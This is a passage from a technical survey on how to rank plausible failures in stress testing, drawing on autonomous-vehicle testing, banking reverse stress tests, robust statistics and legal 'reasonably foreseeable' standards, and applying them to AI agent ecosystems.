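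$$d(\mathbf{x}) = \sqrt{(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})}.$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ holds the means, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much each disturbance varies and how the disturbances vary together. If the disturbances are independent, the tester divides each deviation by its standard deviation, squares the results, adds them and takes the square root. A payment overrun of 2 seconds and an identity overrun of 8 seconds are 2 and 4 standard deviations, so $d = \sqrt{4 + 16}$, or about 4.5.

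Correlation changes the distance. If both services run on the same cloud provider, their overruns might have a correlation of 0.8. If both then run 2 standard deviations late, the distance is 2.1, compared with 2.8 for independent services. If one runs 2 standard deviations late and the other 2 early, the distance is 6.3.

The tester needs only means and covariances, not a full distribution. Distance and density give the same ranking for a normal distribution, and also for other elliptical distributions, whose lines of equal density are ellipses, as long as the density falls steadily away from the mean.

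For yes-or-no events, the ranking can be badly wrong. In the example of the twenty purchasing agents, each possible cause can be coded as 1 if it occurs and 0 if it does not. The faulty update has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its occurrence lies about 100 standard deviations from the mean. Three separate misreadings, each with a probability of 1 in 100, have a combined distance of about 17. This measure therefore ranks the three misreadings as far more plausible than the update, although the update is about 100 times as probable.

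*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) uses the distance in AST for a simulated car approaching a crosswalk. At each step, the search picks two components of each pedestrian's acceleration and four errors in the car's measurements of that pedestrian. The reference distribution is normal with mean zero, so the average pedestrian keeps a constant speed and direction. Its variances are 0.01 for lateral acceleration and 0.1 for longitudinal acceleration and for sensor errors. A lateral acceleration of 0.3 metres per second squared therefore has a distance of 3, while the same longitudinal acceleration has a distance of 0.95. The researchers set these variances by hand to get pedestrians to cross the street, and they note that real pedestrians may also respond to the car's position.

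Their penalty for each step is $\log(1 + d)$, where $d$ is the size of the deviation. One deviation of size 3 adds a penalty of 1.4, and three deviations of size 1 add 2.1, so the search favours the single large one. Under a normal density, the three small deviations are more likely. Their penalty does not match any probability distribution over an unbounded range, because a density proportional to $1/(1+d)$ has an infinite total. *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (2020) drops the logarithm and penalises $d$ itself. Koren and colleagues, in their 2020 formulation of AST, recommend a reward proportional to the log probability but also use $d$ for the crosswalk. The same pedestrian model can therefore yield different "most likely" collisions under different penalties.

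The results also show that scoring by density penalises ordinary sensor noise. In the first of three scenarios, Monte Carlo tree search found a collision with a total reward of −131. Setting the sensor errors on that path to zero would raise the reward to −71, so small errors made up nearly half of the penalty. A deep reinforcement learning program reached −62 with a smoother path and sparser errors. The reward thus favours collisions in which the sensors, unlike real ones, work almost perfectly. In two of the three scenarios the pedestrian was to blame, and Koren, Alsaif and colleagues concede that such collisions do not help the designer improve the car.

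### The worst loss within a plausibility limit

Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2009), in *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios*, turn the distance into a limit. The tester chooses a radius $k$ and looks for the greatest loss $L$ inside it:

$$\max_{\mathbf{x}} \ L(\mathbf{x}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(\mathbf{x}) \le k.$$

The booking agent's combined overrun has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{5}$ seconds. With $k = 3$, the worst combined overrun is $3\sqrt{5}$, or about 6.7 seconds, and the agent keeps its seat. It first fails when $k$ reaches about 4.5.

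The main example is a portfolio of 100 loans in Swiss francs, worth 1 million euros in all, with an expected profit of about 16,000 euros. A risk manager might test it by supposing that the economy shrinks by 3 per cent, which in the model lies 5.42 standard deviations from the mean. For borrowers with a 2 per cent chance of default, the expected profit falls only to 15,950 euros. This result would falsely reassure the manager, because the worst scenario at the same distance gives an expected loss of 98,101 euros, more than the 80,000 euros of capital that regulators require for the portfolio.

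How implausible a distance of 5.42 is depends on the shape of the distribution. A fall at least that large has a probability of about 1 in 34 million under a normal distribution, but about 1 in 780 under a Student distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same variance. Breuer and colleagues estimated their covariance matrix from simulated risk factors that were not normally distributed, so the distance alone does not determine the probability. Tail shape also matters in *Stress Scenario Selection by Empirical Likelihood*, where Glasserman, Kang and Kang have to justify their method separately for normal, Laplace and Student distributions because the spread of the risk factors after an extreme loss behaves differently in each.

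There is no rule for choosing the radius $k$, and the choice can also determine which failure the search reports. Within 2 standard deviations, the worst case for the franc loans is a weaker franc, because the bank's margin is then worth fewer euros. Within 4, it is a franc 3.78 standard deviations stronger, because borrowers then owe more in euros and default. For borrowers with better credit ratings, the worst case is still a weaker franc within 4 standard deviations, but a stronger one within 6.

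Testing one disturbance at a time can miss much of the damage. At $k = 4$, the exchange rate alone accounts for 65.3 per cent of the worst-case loss on the riskier franc loans. Adding the separate effects of interest rates and economic output brings the total to 65.8 per cent. The remaining third arises only when the factors move together.

Testers often want to fix one disturbance and must then choose values for the others. Breuer and colleagues prove that, for elliptical distributions, setting the others to their expected values given the fixed one produces the most plausible scenario. Suppose the payment service runs 2 standard deviations late and its correlation with the identity check is 0.8. The identity check's expected delay is then 1.6 standard deviations, and using that value gives a distance of 2. Leaving the identity check at its usual time gives a distance of 3.3, which is less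 plausible.

#### The effect of adding disturbances

Earlier researchers defined the limit as a region containing a fixed share of the probability, such as 95 per cent. The radius of that region grows with the number of risk factors. Breuer and colleagues describe two managers with the same bond portfolio, one using 150 risk factors and the other 310. The second calculates a maximum loss 1.4 times as large, only because of the extra factors. The same problem arises when searching for agent failures. With two independent normal disturbances and a 95 per cent region, the search can push one of them to 2.4 standard deviations. With twenty, it can push that one to 5.6, even if the eighteen added disturbances have no effect on the outcome.

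Fixing the radius instead stops irrelevant disturbances from affecting the maximum loss. But when there are many disturbances, a fixed radius excludes most ordinary conditions. A radius of 3 contains 98.9 per cent of draws with two disturbances and only 1.7 per cent with twenty. Conditions outside a fixed radius are therefore not necessarily implausible. A later version of the method, in *Systematic stress tests with entropic plausibility constraints* (Breuer and Csiszár, 2013), replaces single scenarios with whole distributions close to the reference one.

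### Reverse stress testing

A reverse stress test fixes the loss and looks for its most likely cause:

$$\max_{\mathbf{x}} \ p(\mathbf{x}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(\mathbf{x}) \ge \ell.$$

AST solves the same kind of problem over a sequence of steps. When the loss is a weighted sum of the risk factors, $L(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{x}$, and their distribution is elliptical with mean zero, Cohort, Corbetta and Laachir (2021), in *Analytical scores for stress scenarios*, give the answer directly:

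$$\mathbf{x}^* = \ell\,\frac{\Sigma\mathbf{w}}{\mathbf{w}^\top \Sigma\,\mathbf{w}}.$$

For the booking agent, $\ell$ is 10 and both weights are 1. The most likely failure is a payment overrun of 2 seconds and an identity overrun of 8 seconds, which divides the 10-second total in proportion to the two variances. Adding disturbances that do not affect the loss does not change this result.

Cohort and colleagues use the answer to judge hand-written scenarios. A scenario's score is its density divided by that of the most likely scenario with the same loss, so the best possible score is 1. A test in which both of the booking agent's services run 5 seconds over also loses the seat but scores 0.004. In a trial with 264 bond portfolios, adding four scenarios to the original six raised the average score from 0.42 to 0.53. For one portfolio, a new scenario caused 2.2 times the loss of the old one and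 had a density about 19 times as high. Cohort and colleagues recommend using the score to reject poor scenarios and warn against treating a high score as approval.

In a 2026 reverse stress test, the European Central Bank (ECB) asked 110 banks which geopolitical events could lower their core capital ratio (the ratio of best-quality capital to risk-weighted assets) by 3 percentage points. Each bank designed its own plausible scenario, according to Cyprus Mail's *ECB finds banks can model geopolitical shocks but gaps remain* (2026). In July, the ECB (2026) reported that banks could tailor scenarios to their own risks but that some of their stress-testing frameworks had weaknesses.

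Hurlin, Lajaunie and Pull (2026), in *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios*, propose a formal version of this exercise. They calculate how an index of geopolitical tension and economic variables together affect loan defaults and capital, then find the scenario with the highest probability density among those that breach a capital threshold. They set the threshold at 97 per cent of the starting capital ratio. For a bank that starts at 15 per cent, this is a fall of only 0.45 percentage points, so the search would return a much milder and more likely scenario than the ECB's test requires.

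They score the plausibility of the result by the probability that a random draw lies at least as far from the mean. With $m$ normally distributed risk factors, this is

$$P\left(\chi^2_m \ge d(\mathbf{x}^*)^2\right),$$

where $\chi^2_m$ is the sum of $m$ squared independent standard normal variables. They recommend the score for comparing scenarios across models because changing the units does not alter it. The number of risk factors does alter it, though. For the booking agent, $d^2$ is 20 and the score is about 1 in 22,000. If the tester adds eighteen disturbances that have no effect on the booking, the score for the same failure rises to 46 per cent. The actual probability of losing the seat is about 1 in 260,000 in both models.

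### Reporting every near-best scenario

A single scenario can hide others that are nearly as likely, so Hurlin and colleagues also propose reporting a set. It contains every scenario that breaches the threshold and whose density is within a chosen factor $c$ of the best one:

$$p(\mathbf{x}) \ge \frac{p(\mathbf{x}^*)}{c}.$$

(They write $c$ as $e^{\varepsilon/2}$. For normal distributions, the set then contains the failures whose squared distance is within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest.) If a system fails in two mirror-image regions, as in the example from Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, the set includes parts of both.

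For the booking agent with $c = 10$, the set is a thin region along the failure boundary. At one end, the payment service overruns by 0.1 seconds and the identity check by 9.9 seconds. At the other end, the payment service overruns by 3.9 seconds and the identity check by 6.1 seconds. An engineer can see that a slow identity check is the main problem and that the exact split between the two delays hardly matters.

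The set is infinite, so Hurlin and colleagues reduce it to a list, typically of 5 to 12 scenarios. They start the search from many points to find separate regions of failure. They also fix geopolitical tension at several levels and, at each level, look for the most likely economic conditions that cause a breach. After sampling around these solutions, they put the most likely scenario first on the list and repeatedly add the candidate farthest from those already chosen. This rule makes the list varied, but it tends to pick candidates at the edge of the set, so most of the list may be close to the least plausible scenarios that the factor allows.

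The choice of $c$ matters in the same way as the choice of $k$. For the purchasing agents, factors of 10 and 100 both return only the faulty update and the bulk instruction. A factor of 120 adds all 1,140 trios of separate misreadings. Separate misreadings cause nine tenths of the failures, but a tester who chose a factor of 100, thinking it generous, would see none of them.

Extra disturbances also weaken this method. With a factor of 10, the booking agent's set covers about four fifths of the total failure probability. After the tester adds eighteen irrelevant disturbances, the set covers less than a thousandth, because in almost every failure some of the added disturbances are away from their averages. The set can still describe the kinds of failure accurately, but its members no longer resemble typical failures in every detail.

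### Configurations behind large losses

*Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations* (Deo, June 2026) proposes a definition of plausibility based on how large losses arise. The method comes from large-deviations theory, which studies how quickly the probability of an event shrinks as the event becomes more extreme.

Deo first puts the risk factors on a common tail scale, replacing each value $t$ of factor $i$ with

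$$\Lambda_i(t) = -\log P(\xi_i > t),$$

where $\xi_i$ is the random value of that factor. A delay that 1 call in 1,000 exceeds and a price rise that 1 day in 1,000 exceeds both become 6.9. The result is the same whether the tester measures the delay in seconds or on a log scale.

On this scale, a rate function $\varphi^*$ describes how quickly the probability of a combination falls as the combination grows more extreme. Let $\Gamma$ be the set of combinations that lead to a large loss. Those with the lowest rate form the dominant set,

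$$\mathcal{S} = \arg\min_{\mathbf{z} \in \Gamma} \varphi^*(\mathbf{z}),$$

and a scenario is plausible if it lies near $\mathcal{S}$ after rescaling. Deo proves that as the loss threshold rises, the fraction of large losses that arise in any other way shrinks exponentially. The theorem doesn't say how high the threshold must be before this fraction is small.

For example, suppose two tools have independent delays, and each delay exceeds $t$ with probability $e^{-t^\alpha}$, which is a Weibull distribution. If $\alpha$ is greater than 1, a very long total delay most likely comes from both tools being slow by similar amounts. If $\alpha$ is less than 1, it most likely comes from one extremely slow tool, so $\mathcal{S}$ contains two configurations, one for each tool. An engineer would respond differently in the two cases. Which case applies depends on the tails of the distributions, and records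 of ordinary days contain little information about those tails.

Deo also uses the definition to generate scenarios from a limited number of samples. The procedure stretches each sample, multiplying its largest factor by a number $s$ and its smaller factors by less. With $s = 2$, a sample of (100, 1) becomes (200, 1.1). The procedure then keeps the stretched samples whose loss exceeds the threshold. Deo proves that this stretching makes large losses more common without changing the dominant set.

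#### The two network experiments

Deo tested the generator on two simulated financial networks. In one, 30 insurers share the losses on 10 insured objects, and the total loss is the amount by which their losses exceed their capital. In the other, 30 banks owe each other money and face 20 outside shocks, and the total loss is the debt they fail to pay. The bank network was tested in three forms: a single hub, a densely linked core with a periphery, and links between all banks. The risk factors had Weibull distributions joined by a t-copula, which models dependence in which extreme values tend to occur together.

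Deo gave each generator between 250 and 1,000 samples from which to reproduce the losses beyond a high threshold, then compared the results with a reference run of 1 million samples. Deo repeated this procedure 1,000 times. One benchmark used the correct distribution for each risk factor but joined them with a Gaussian copula, in which extremes coincide less often. The other benchmark reused any samples that exceeded the threshold.

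For the banks, the stretched samples matched the reference more closely than either benchmark did at a threshold that 1 per cent of losses exceed, whatever the pattern of links. For the insurers, Deo also used a threshold that 1 loss in 1,000 exceeds. The Gaussian copula produced no losses above it in 100,000 samples, whereas the true distribution would produce about 100.

A second experiment at this higher threshold measured how many institutions were in distress and how concentrated the losses were, for both the insurers and the fully linked banks. The stretched samples stayed close to the reference on both measures. Deo reports that neither benchmark produced any stressed samples, which is surprising for the benchmark that reuses samples, because a set of 1,000 would contain one such loss on average. Even so, one or two losses would be far too few to describe a distribution.

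The Gaussian copula failed even though it had the correct distribution for each factor, much like the model that treated the purchasing agents' updates as independent. The experiments are weaker evidence that stretching would work on real records, because all the data came from a distribution chosen to satisfy the theory. A fitted t-copula would also have been a stronger benchmark.

### Which assumptions hold for agents

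The assumption of continuous risk factors is reasonable for response times, spending and the load on a shared tool, but it fails for model updates, forged records and the wording of messages. Deo's procedure cannot stretch a yes-or-no event, such as whether an update is faulty. A tester could turn messages into numerical vectors and calculate Mahalanobis distances between them, but these distances would measure how unusual a message is within that representation, which may differ from how rarely users send it.

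Deo also assumes that when all the risk factors grow together, the loss grows roughly in proportion to them, or to a power of them, which a transformation can correct. Losses from unwanted stock or unpaid bills may grow this way over some range. A leak of a private record either happens or does not, so its loss can't grow this way unless the tester counts the records leaked.

Smooth tails are doubtful even for delays. If a tool times out after 30 seconds, no delay can exceed that limit, and the timeout becomes a separate event with its own consequences. Deo's condition on the tails also rules out log-normal and power-law distributions, because their $-\log P(\xi > t)$ grows more slowly than any power of $t$. Response times may well follow such distributions. A tester could try using the logarithms of both the delay and the loss, but would then have to recheck the conditions.

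A stable history is probably the hardest requirement to meet. Hurlin and colleagues estimate their covariance matrix from historical data and allow for adjustments when the economy changes. An agent ecosystem may change before a tester has enough data to estimate one. With five measurements for each of twenty agents, the matrix covers 100 disturbances, and the tester needs at least 101 observations to invert it. If the tester records one observation a day and a supplier replaces the model every month, each version yields about 30. Measurements of individual tool calls accumulate much faster, so the tester of a busy service could estimate how delays vary together within one version, but not how they will change with the next version.

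A tester can still use these measures for part of the problem by treating discrete events separately. For each event $c$, such as a faulty update, the tester would estimate how delays and costs vary once $c$ has happened, and use that to estimate $P(\text{failure} \mid c)$. Multiplying this by $p(c)$ gives the probability that $c$ happens and a failure follows. This probability has no units, so the tester can compare it across events. The tester still needs a value for $p(c)$, and cannot estimate it from a few months of records when an update goes wrong only once in many years.

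## Plausibility from bounds, sets of distributions and legal standards

A tester who cannot estimate how often a supplier ships a faulty update may still know what the supplier's contract allows, or that the rate lies between two values. This knowledge is less informative than a probability distribution, but the tester can use it to rule some failures out of a search and sometimes to rank the rest.

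### Limits taken from a specification

Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the software of a commercial self-driving truck by adding errors to its estimate of where the nearest vehicle was. They set a limit on how inaccurate a sensor may be and searched for failures as if the truck's sensor only just met that limit. They did this instead of measuring real sensor errors, which are skewed, expensive to measure and specific to each hardware configuration. The permitted errors are Gaussian with mean zero and a standard deviation of $0.02x + 1$ along the road and $0.00625y + 0.2$ across it, where $x$ and $y$ are the distances to the other vehicle. If the distances are in metres, the standard deviation along the road is 2 metres for a vehicle 50 metres ahead.

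Warner and colleagues argue that any sensor meeting the requirement should be at least as safe as the simulated one, because its errors are no larger. But the simulated errors are drawn from a Gaussian, which has no maximum, so the model limits their spread but not the size of any single error. At 50 metres, about 1 draw in 370 is wrong by more than 6 metres.

The argument also assumes that smaller errors are always safer. A badly mounted sensor that always overstates distances by half a metre stays well inside the permitted spread, but independent draws would almost never reproduce such a constant error, as with the dirty lens in the crosswalk experiment. Software agents can break the assumption too, since a purchasing agent that rejects a price ten times too high might accept one that is 8 per cent too high.

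For agents, the nearest equivalent of a sensor requirement is a service contract. If a supplier promises that its payment service will be available 99.9 per cent of the time, the service may be down for 43 minutes in a 30-day month. A search could place all 43 minutes in the busiest hour without breaching the contract. If the booking agent then loses customers' seats, its developers have to fix the agent. A two-hour outage would be the supplier's breach. Release rules can also set limits. If a company lets at most two of its twenty agents change model on the same day, and can enforce that rule, the search need not consider an update that breaks all twenty at once. There is no similar contract that limits how unclearly users may write.

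Hard limits on the size of disturbances may also let a controller keep a system safe forever. *Synthesis of safety certificates for discrete-time uncertain systems via convex optimization* (Fochesato, Wang and colleagues, 2025) designs controllers for linear systems with random disturbances. If those disturbances have no maximum size, the system eventually leaves its safe region with probability one, and the designer can only limit the chance of this happening within a fixed period.

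A limit alone gives a search no basis for preferring one permitted failure over another. Dawson and Fan (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to breaking things*, allow the prior over disturbances to come either from historical data or from constraints on where the system will operate. Turning a constraint into a prior also requires choosing how to spread probability over the permitted range, which the constraint doesn't determine. Suppose a contract allows delays between 0.1 and 10 seconds. If a tester spreads the probability evenly over seconds, delays under 1 second get a 9 per cent chance. If the tester spreads it evenly over the logarithm of the delay, they get 50 per cent.

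### The largest set of deviations a system tolerates

Another approach leaves out probabilities altogether and calculates how far the environment can depart from its expected behaviour before the system becomes unsafe. Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems*, describe the environment as a set of states with permitted moves between them. A deviation $d$ is a set of extra moves, such as a user pressing a key at an unexpected moment. The system tolerates $d$ if

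$$E_d \,\|\, C \models P,$$

which means that the controller $C$, running together with the environment $E$ plus the extra moves in $d$, still satisfies the safety property $P$. The result of the analysis is the list of largest tolerated deviations, those to which no further move can be added without losing either safety or feasibility.

The main example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients fatal overdoses. A nurse types "x" for X-rays or "e" for electrons, presses enter, waits for a ready message and types "b" to fire. The X-ray beam is dangerous unless a metal part called the flattener has rotated into place. An ordinary verification tool confirms that the machine is safe if nurses follow this sequence exactly. It is also safe if a nurse presses enter repeatedly, but not if a nurse selects electrons, moves back up the screen, changes to X-rays and fires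 before the flattener has finished rotating. The analysis finds this deviation, which is an ordinary correction of a typing mistake, without an estimate of how often nurses mistype.

The same calculation can compare designs. The older Therac-20, whose hardware locks stopped the beam until the flattener was in place, tolerates every disturbance that the Therac-25 tolerates, and more. Meira-Góes and colleagues changed the Therac-25's software to ignore the keyboard until the flattener had turned, which made the two machines equally tolerant.

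A booking agent's workflow of request, confirmation and payment could be modelled in this way, with extra moves for a user who changes the date after confirming or a tool that sends its reply twice. Message content would be much harder to fit into a finite list of moves. The number of possible deviations also grows very quickly. *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations* (Shih, Lim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with one machine and a storage slot for one part, which has 101 possible extra moves and therefore $2^{101}$, or about $2.5 \times 10^{30}$, possible deviations.

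In *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems*, Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) search for small deviations that make a learned controller break its requirement in systems with continuous measurements. Ranking deviations by size doesn't require a probability distribution, but the tester has to decide how to measure size, and a small deviation is not necessarily a common one.

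### Sets of distributions around a reference

A tester who has a rough distribution but doesn't trust it can consider every distribution close to it. Such a collection is called an ambiguity set. The usual measure of closeness is relative entropy. In the notation of Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events*, the relative entropy of an alternative $Q$ with respect to the reference $P$ is

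$$R(Q\|P) = \mathbb{E}_Q\left[\ln \frac{dQ}{dP}\right],$$

the average, under $Q$, of the logarithm of how much more probable $Q$ makes each outcome than $P$ does. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The distance between a fair coin and one that lands heads 57 per cent of the time is about 0.01 nats. The ambiguity set contains every $Q$ with $R(Q\|P) \le \eta$, where $\eta$ is the radius.

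#### The highest failure probability in the set

Let $A$ be a failure with probability $p$ under the reference and $q$ under the alternative. The relative entropy splits into parts:

$$R(Q\|P) = q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p} + q\,R_A + (1-q)\,R_{\bar{A}}.$$

Here $R_A$ is the relative entropy between the two distributions once $A$ has happened, and $R_{\bar{A}}$ is the same quantity once it has not. Neither can be negative. Both are zero if $Q$ multiplies the probability of every path to $A$ by the same factor and rescales everything else by another. Raising $q$ in this way uses up the least distance, so the highest failure probability in the set is the larger solution of

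$$q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p} = \eta.$$

With $\eta = 0.01$, the probability of a failure can rise from a reference value of 1 in 10,000 to about 3.8 in 1,000, or from 1 in 100,000 to about 2.3 in 1,000. The first failure is ten times as probable as the second at the reference values, but less than twice as probable at the raised values. The probability of a common failure rises much less in relative terms, and can go from 10 per cent to about 14.5 per cent.

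The rare failures converge because $p$ enters the calculation only through a logarithm. When $p$ is far below $q$ and both are small, the solution is close to

$$q \approx \frac{\eta}{\ln(q/p) - 1},$$

so dividing $p$ by ten adds only 2.3 to the logarithm. A smaller radius helps little. At 0.001 nats the two failures rise to 8.2 and 3.8 in 10,000, and their ratio is still only about 2.

The tester must choose which event to call $A$. If $A$ is failure of any kind, the worst distribution multiplies the probability of every failure path by the same factor, so the most likely path stays the same. The order becomes less certain only when the tester computes a separate worst case for each failure. The two upper values above come from two different distributions, since a single distribution would have to split the 0.01 nats between both failures.

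#### Other ways to measure distance

Relative entropy limits only the average of the logarithm, so an alternative distribution can make a rare event hundreds of times more probable at little cost. *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Renyi divergence* (2013) proposes a family of stricter measures for rare events, which Birrell and colleagues develop further. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is

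$$R_2(Q\|P) = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln \mathbb{E}_Q\left[\frac{dQ}{dP}\right].$$

It averages the ratio itself, so very large ratios count for more. A still stricter rule limits the probability of every event to a fixed multiple of its probability in the reference. The results for the same two failures are as follows.

| Distributions allowed | 1 in 10,000 rises to | 1 in 100,000 rises to | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
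| Relative entropy up to 0.01 | 3.8 in 1,000 | 2.3 in 1,000 | 1.7 |
| Rényi divergence of order 2 up to 0.01 | 1.5 in 1,000 | 4.6 in 10,000 | 3.3 |
| No event more than 3 times as probable | 3 in 10,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 10 |

A radius of 0.01 represents different amounts of doubt under the two divergences, so the last column is the fairer comparison. A limit on the ratio keeps the original ranking intact, but it assumes that the reference is roughly right about rare events. Birrell and colleagues call this assumption untenable in many cases. Their example is 124 failure times for lithium-ion batteries, very few of them early. A tester would want to know what happens if early failures are much more common than the fitted curve implies, but a fixed limit on the ratio excludes those alternatives.

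#### What the set leaves out

If the reference gives an event a probability of zero, so does every distribution in the set, because the relative entropy would otherwise be infinite. Enlarging the radius therefore cannot add a cause that the tester left out of the reference.

A false assumption of independence is different because it leaves joint failures possible. If the tester of the twenty purchasing agents treats their updates as independent, the probability that all twenty are faulty on one day is 1 in $10^{80}$. Among distributions within 0.01 nats of that model, the probability reaches about 6 in 100,000, not far below the 1 in 10,000 for a shared update. The ambiguity set therefore recovers most of the probability that the independence assumption removed, but it would raise the probability of any other event that started at 1 in $10^{80}$ by just as much.

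The method does not account for what an event is, because the limits derived in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (2018) hold for all events with the same reference probability. A tester with a million observations of tool timeouts but only twelve of model releases would want to treat the release figures as far less certain. A single radius cannot express this difference, so the tester would need a separate radius for each kind of disturbance.

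### Setting the radius by what the records could detect

Hansen and Sargent (2010), in *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, choose how much to doubt the reference distribution by asking whether the available data would be enough to distinguish it from the alternative. If two distributions would usually produce similar records, a careful person cannot rule out either one.

To measure this, imagine a statistician who receives a set of records and picks whichever of the two distributions makes them more probable. The detection error probability averages the statistician's two error rates:

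$$\text{DEP} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Pr(\text{picks } Q \text{ when } P \text{ is true}) + \Pr(\text{picks } P \text{ when } Q \text{ is true})\right].$$

A value of 0.5 means that the statistician does no better than chance, and a value near 0 means that the statistician can almost always reach the right answer from the records. *Sovereign Default Risk and Uncertainty Premia* (2015) follows earlier economists in accepting alternatives with a value of at least 0.2, and concedes that giving the two errors equal weight is arbitrary.

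A tester can work this out by hand for a rare failure tracked daily. If the reference rate is 1 in 10,000 a day, the worst alternative within 0.01 nats is 3.8 in 1,000. The statistician picks the alternative if the failure occurs even once. Over 260 days, the reference would produce at least one failure 2.6 per cent of the time, and the alternative would produce none 37.5 per cent of the time. The average of these two error rates is 0.2, so a tester with about nine months of daily records could justify a radius of 0.01 nats under the economists' convention.

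Agents rarely stay the same for that long. With 30 days of records for each version, the highest failure rate that still gives a detection error of 0.2 is about 3 in 100 per day, which is 300 times the reference rate. When a failure's reference rate is very low, the highest acceptable rate after $n$ days is roughly $0.92/n$, so the reference rate hardly affects it.

The limit also depends on the threshold, for which *Minimizing Sensitivity to Model Misspecification* (2018) mentions values of 1 and 5 per cent. With the average defined above, lowering the threshold from 20 to 5 per cent raises the limit after 30 days from 3 to about 7.5 in 100 a day. The same paper sets one radius for the whole model, rather than one for each quantity of interest, so that researchers can compare estimators. A tester who wants to rank failures has a similar reason to use one radius. After 260 days, separate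 calibrations would give upper limits of 3.8 and 3.5 in 1,000 for failures at 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, which almost erases the ranking.

A fixed numerical setting cannot replace this calculation, as an example from economics shows. QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?* explains that economists either cap the relative entropy or attach a penalty to each unit of it. In *Robust Permanent Income*, Hansen, Sargent and Wang applied the same penalty to two models of household saving. Households observe the separate components of their income in the first model but must infer them from the total in the second. For one pair of settings, with 20,000 simulations for each case, the detection error probability was 0.26 in the first model and 0.15 in the second. The same penalty therefore allowed an alternative that was easier to detect in the second model.

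Hansen, Sargent and Wang also warn that they compared only two distributions at a time. A real statistician faces a large family of alternatives, which makes detection harder, so a radius based on pairwise comparisons may be too small.

### Intervals instead of one ranking

The statistician Peter Walley argued in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) that when there is little evidence, an honest report gives a lower and an upper probability. These are the smallest and largest probabilities that any distribution in the set being considered assigns to an event. Tunctürk and colleagues calculated ranges of this kind for their chemical-safety agents.

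Walley later proposed a simple rule for turning counts into intervals. If an event occurred $k$ times in $n$ occasions, its probability lies between

$$\frac{k}{n+s} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{k+s}{n+s},$$

where $s$ is a measure of caution, usually 1 or 2. Suppose that none of a supplier's last 50 releases was faulty. With $s = 2$, the chance that the next one is faulty lies between 0 and 3.8 per cent. If releases come once a month, that is between 0 and 1.3 in 1,000 a day. Suppose also that, over 1,000 days, the company saw a faulty bulk instruction on 5 days and a forged record on 1 day. Their daily probabilities then lie between 5 and 7 in 1,000 and between 1 and 3 in 1,000.

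The tester can now report that the bulk instruction is the most probable of the three, because this is true for every distribution in the set. The tester can't say whether the forged record or the faulty update is more probable. A standard search would have to rank one above the other, and a reader couldn't tell that the records don't support that ranking.

Two failures can sometimes be ranked even when their probability intervals overlap. Suppose the release rate is somewhere between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 a day, while a fifth of releases corrupt currency amounts and a tenth corrupt dates. The probability of a currency fault is then between 2 and 20 in 1,000 a day, and that of a date fault between 1 and 10 in 1,000. These intervals overlap, but currency faults are twice as probable at every release rate. A tester should therefore compare the failures under each distribution in turn and keep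 an order only if it never reverses.

With a set of distributions, most-likely-failure search could discard a failure only if another failure were more likely under every distribution in the set, so the list of remaining failures could be long. Ranking failures by upper probability alone would restore a single order, but it would favour the disturbances the tester knows least about.

### "Reasonably foreseeable" as a test

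Lawmakers and engineers also have to decide which unlikely events a designer must prepare for, and they often use the phrase "reasonably foreseeable". Three texts set quite different tests for what it covers.

#### The EU AI Act

Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems, including other AI systems". The reference to other AI systems makes the definition relevant to agent ecosystems. It covers, for example, a booking agent that another company's agent uses in a way the booking agent's developer never intended.

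The definition repeats the phrase it defines and gives no frequency below which a misuse stops being foreseeable. In practice, the test is the procedure in Article 9, which requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks and to evaluate those that may arise in intended use and under foreseeable misuse. The provider also has to test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds chosen in advance. An auditor could therefore ask why a provider left out a disturbance, and a low ranking in the search would not be a sufficient answer.

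An event can be foreseeable but improbable. Perhaps only 1 message in 10 million to a payment agent contains forged instructions written for that agent, but any developer can foresee that someone will try this attack. A search that discards events with a probability below 1 in a million would exclude it.

#### UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's control. It requires that such a system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". The regulation's guidance considers three kinds of traffic event: another vehicle cuts in, the vehicle ahead leaves the lane and reveals an obstacle, or the vehicle ahead brakes. The test for which of the resulting collisions are preventable uses a simulation of a competent and attentive human driver, who takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and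 another 0.75 seconds to start braking.

For vehicles that cut in, the regulation also contains a formula. If the other vehicle keeps a steady speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the system must avoid a collision whenever the time left before contact is more than

$$\frac{v}{2 \times 6} + 0.35 \text{ seconds},$$

where $v$ is the closing speed in metres per second. The first term is the time that braking at 6 metres per second squared requires, and the 0.35 seconds allow for a delay before the brakes take effect. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second (36 kilometres an hour), the limit is about 1.2 seconds.

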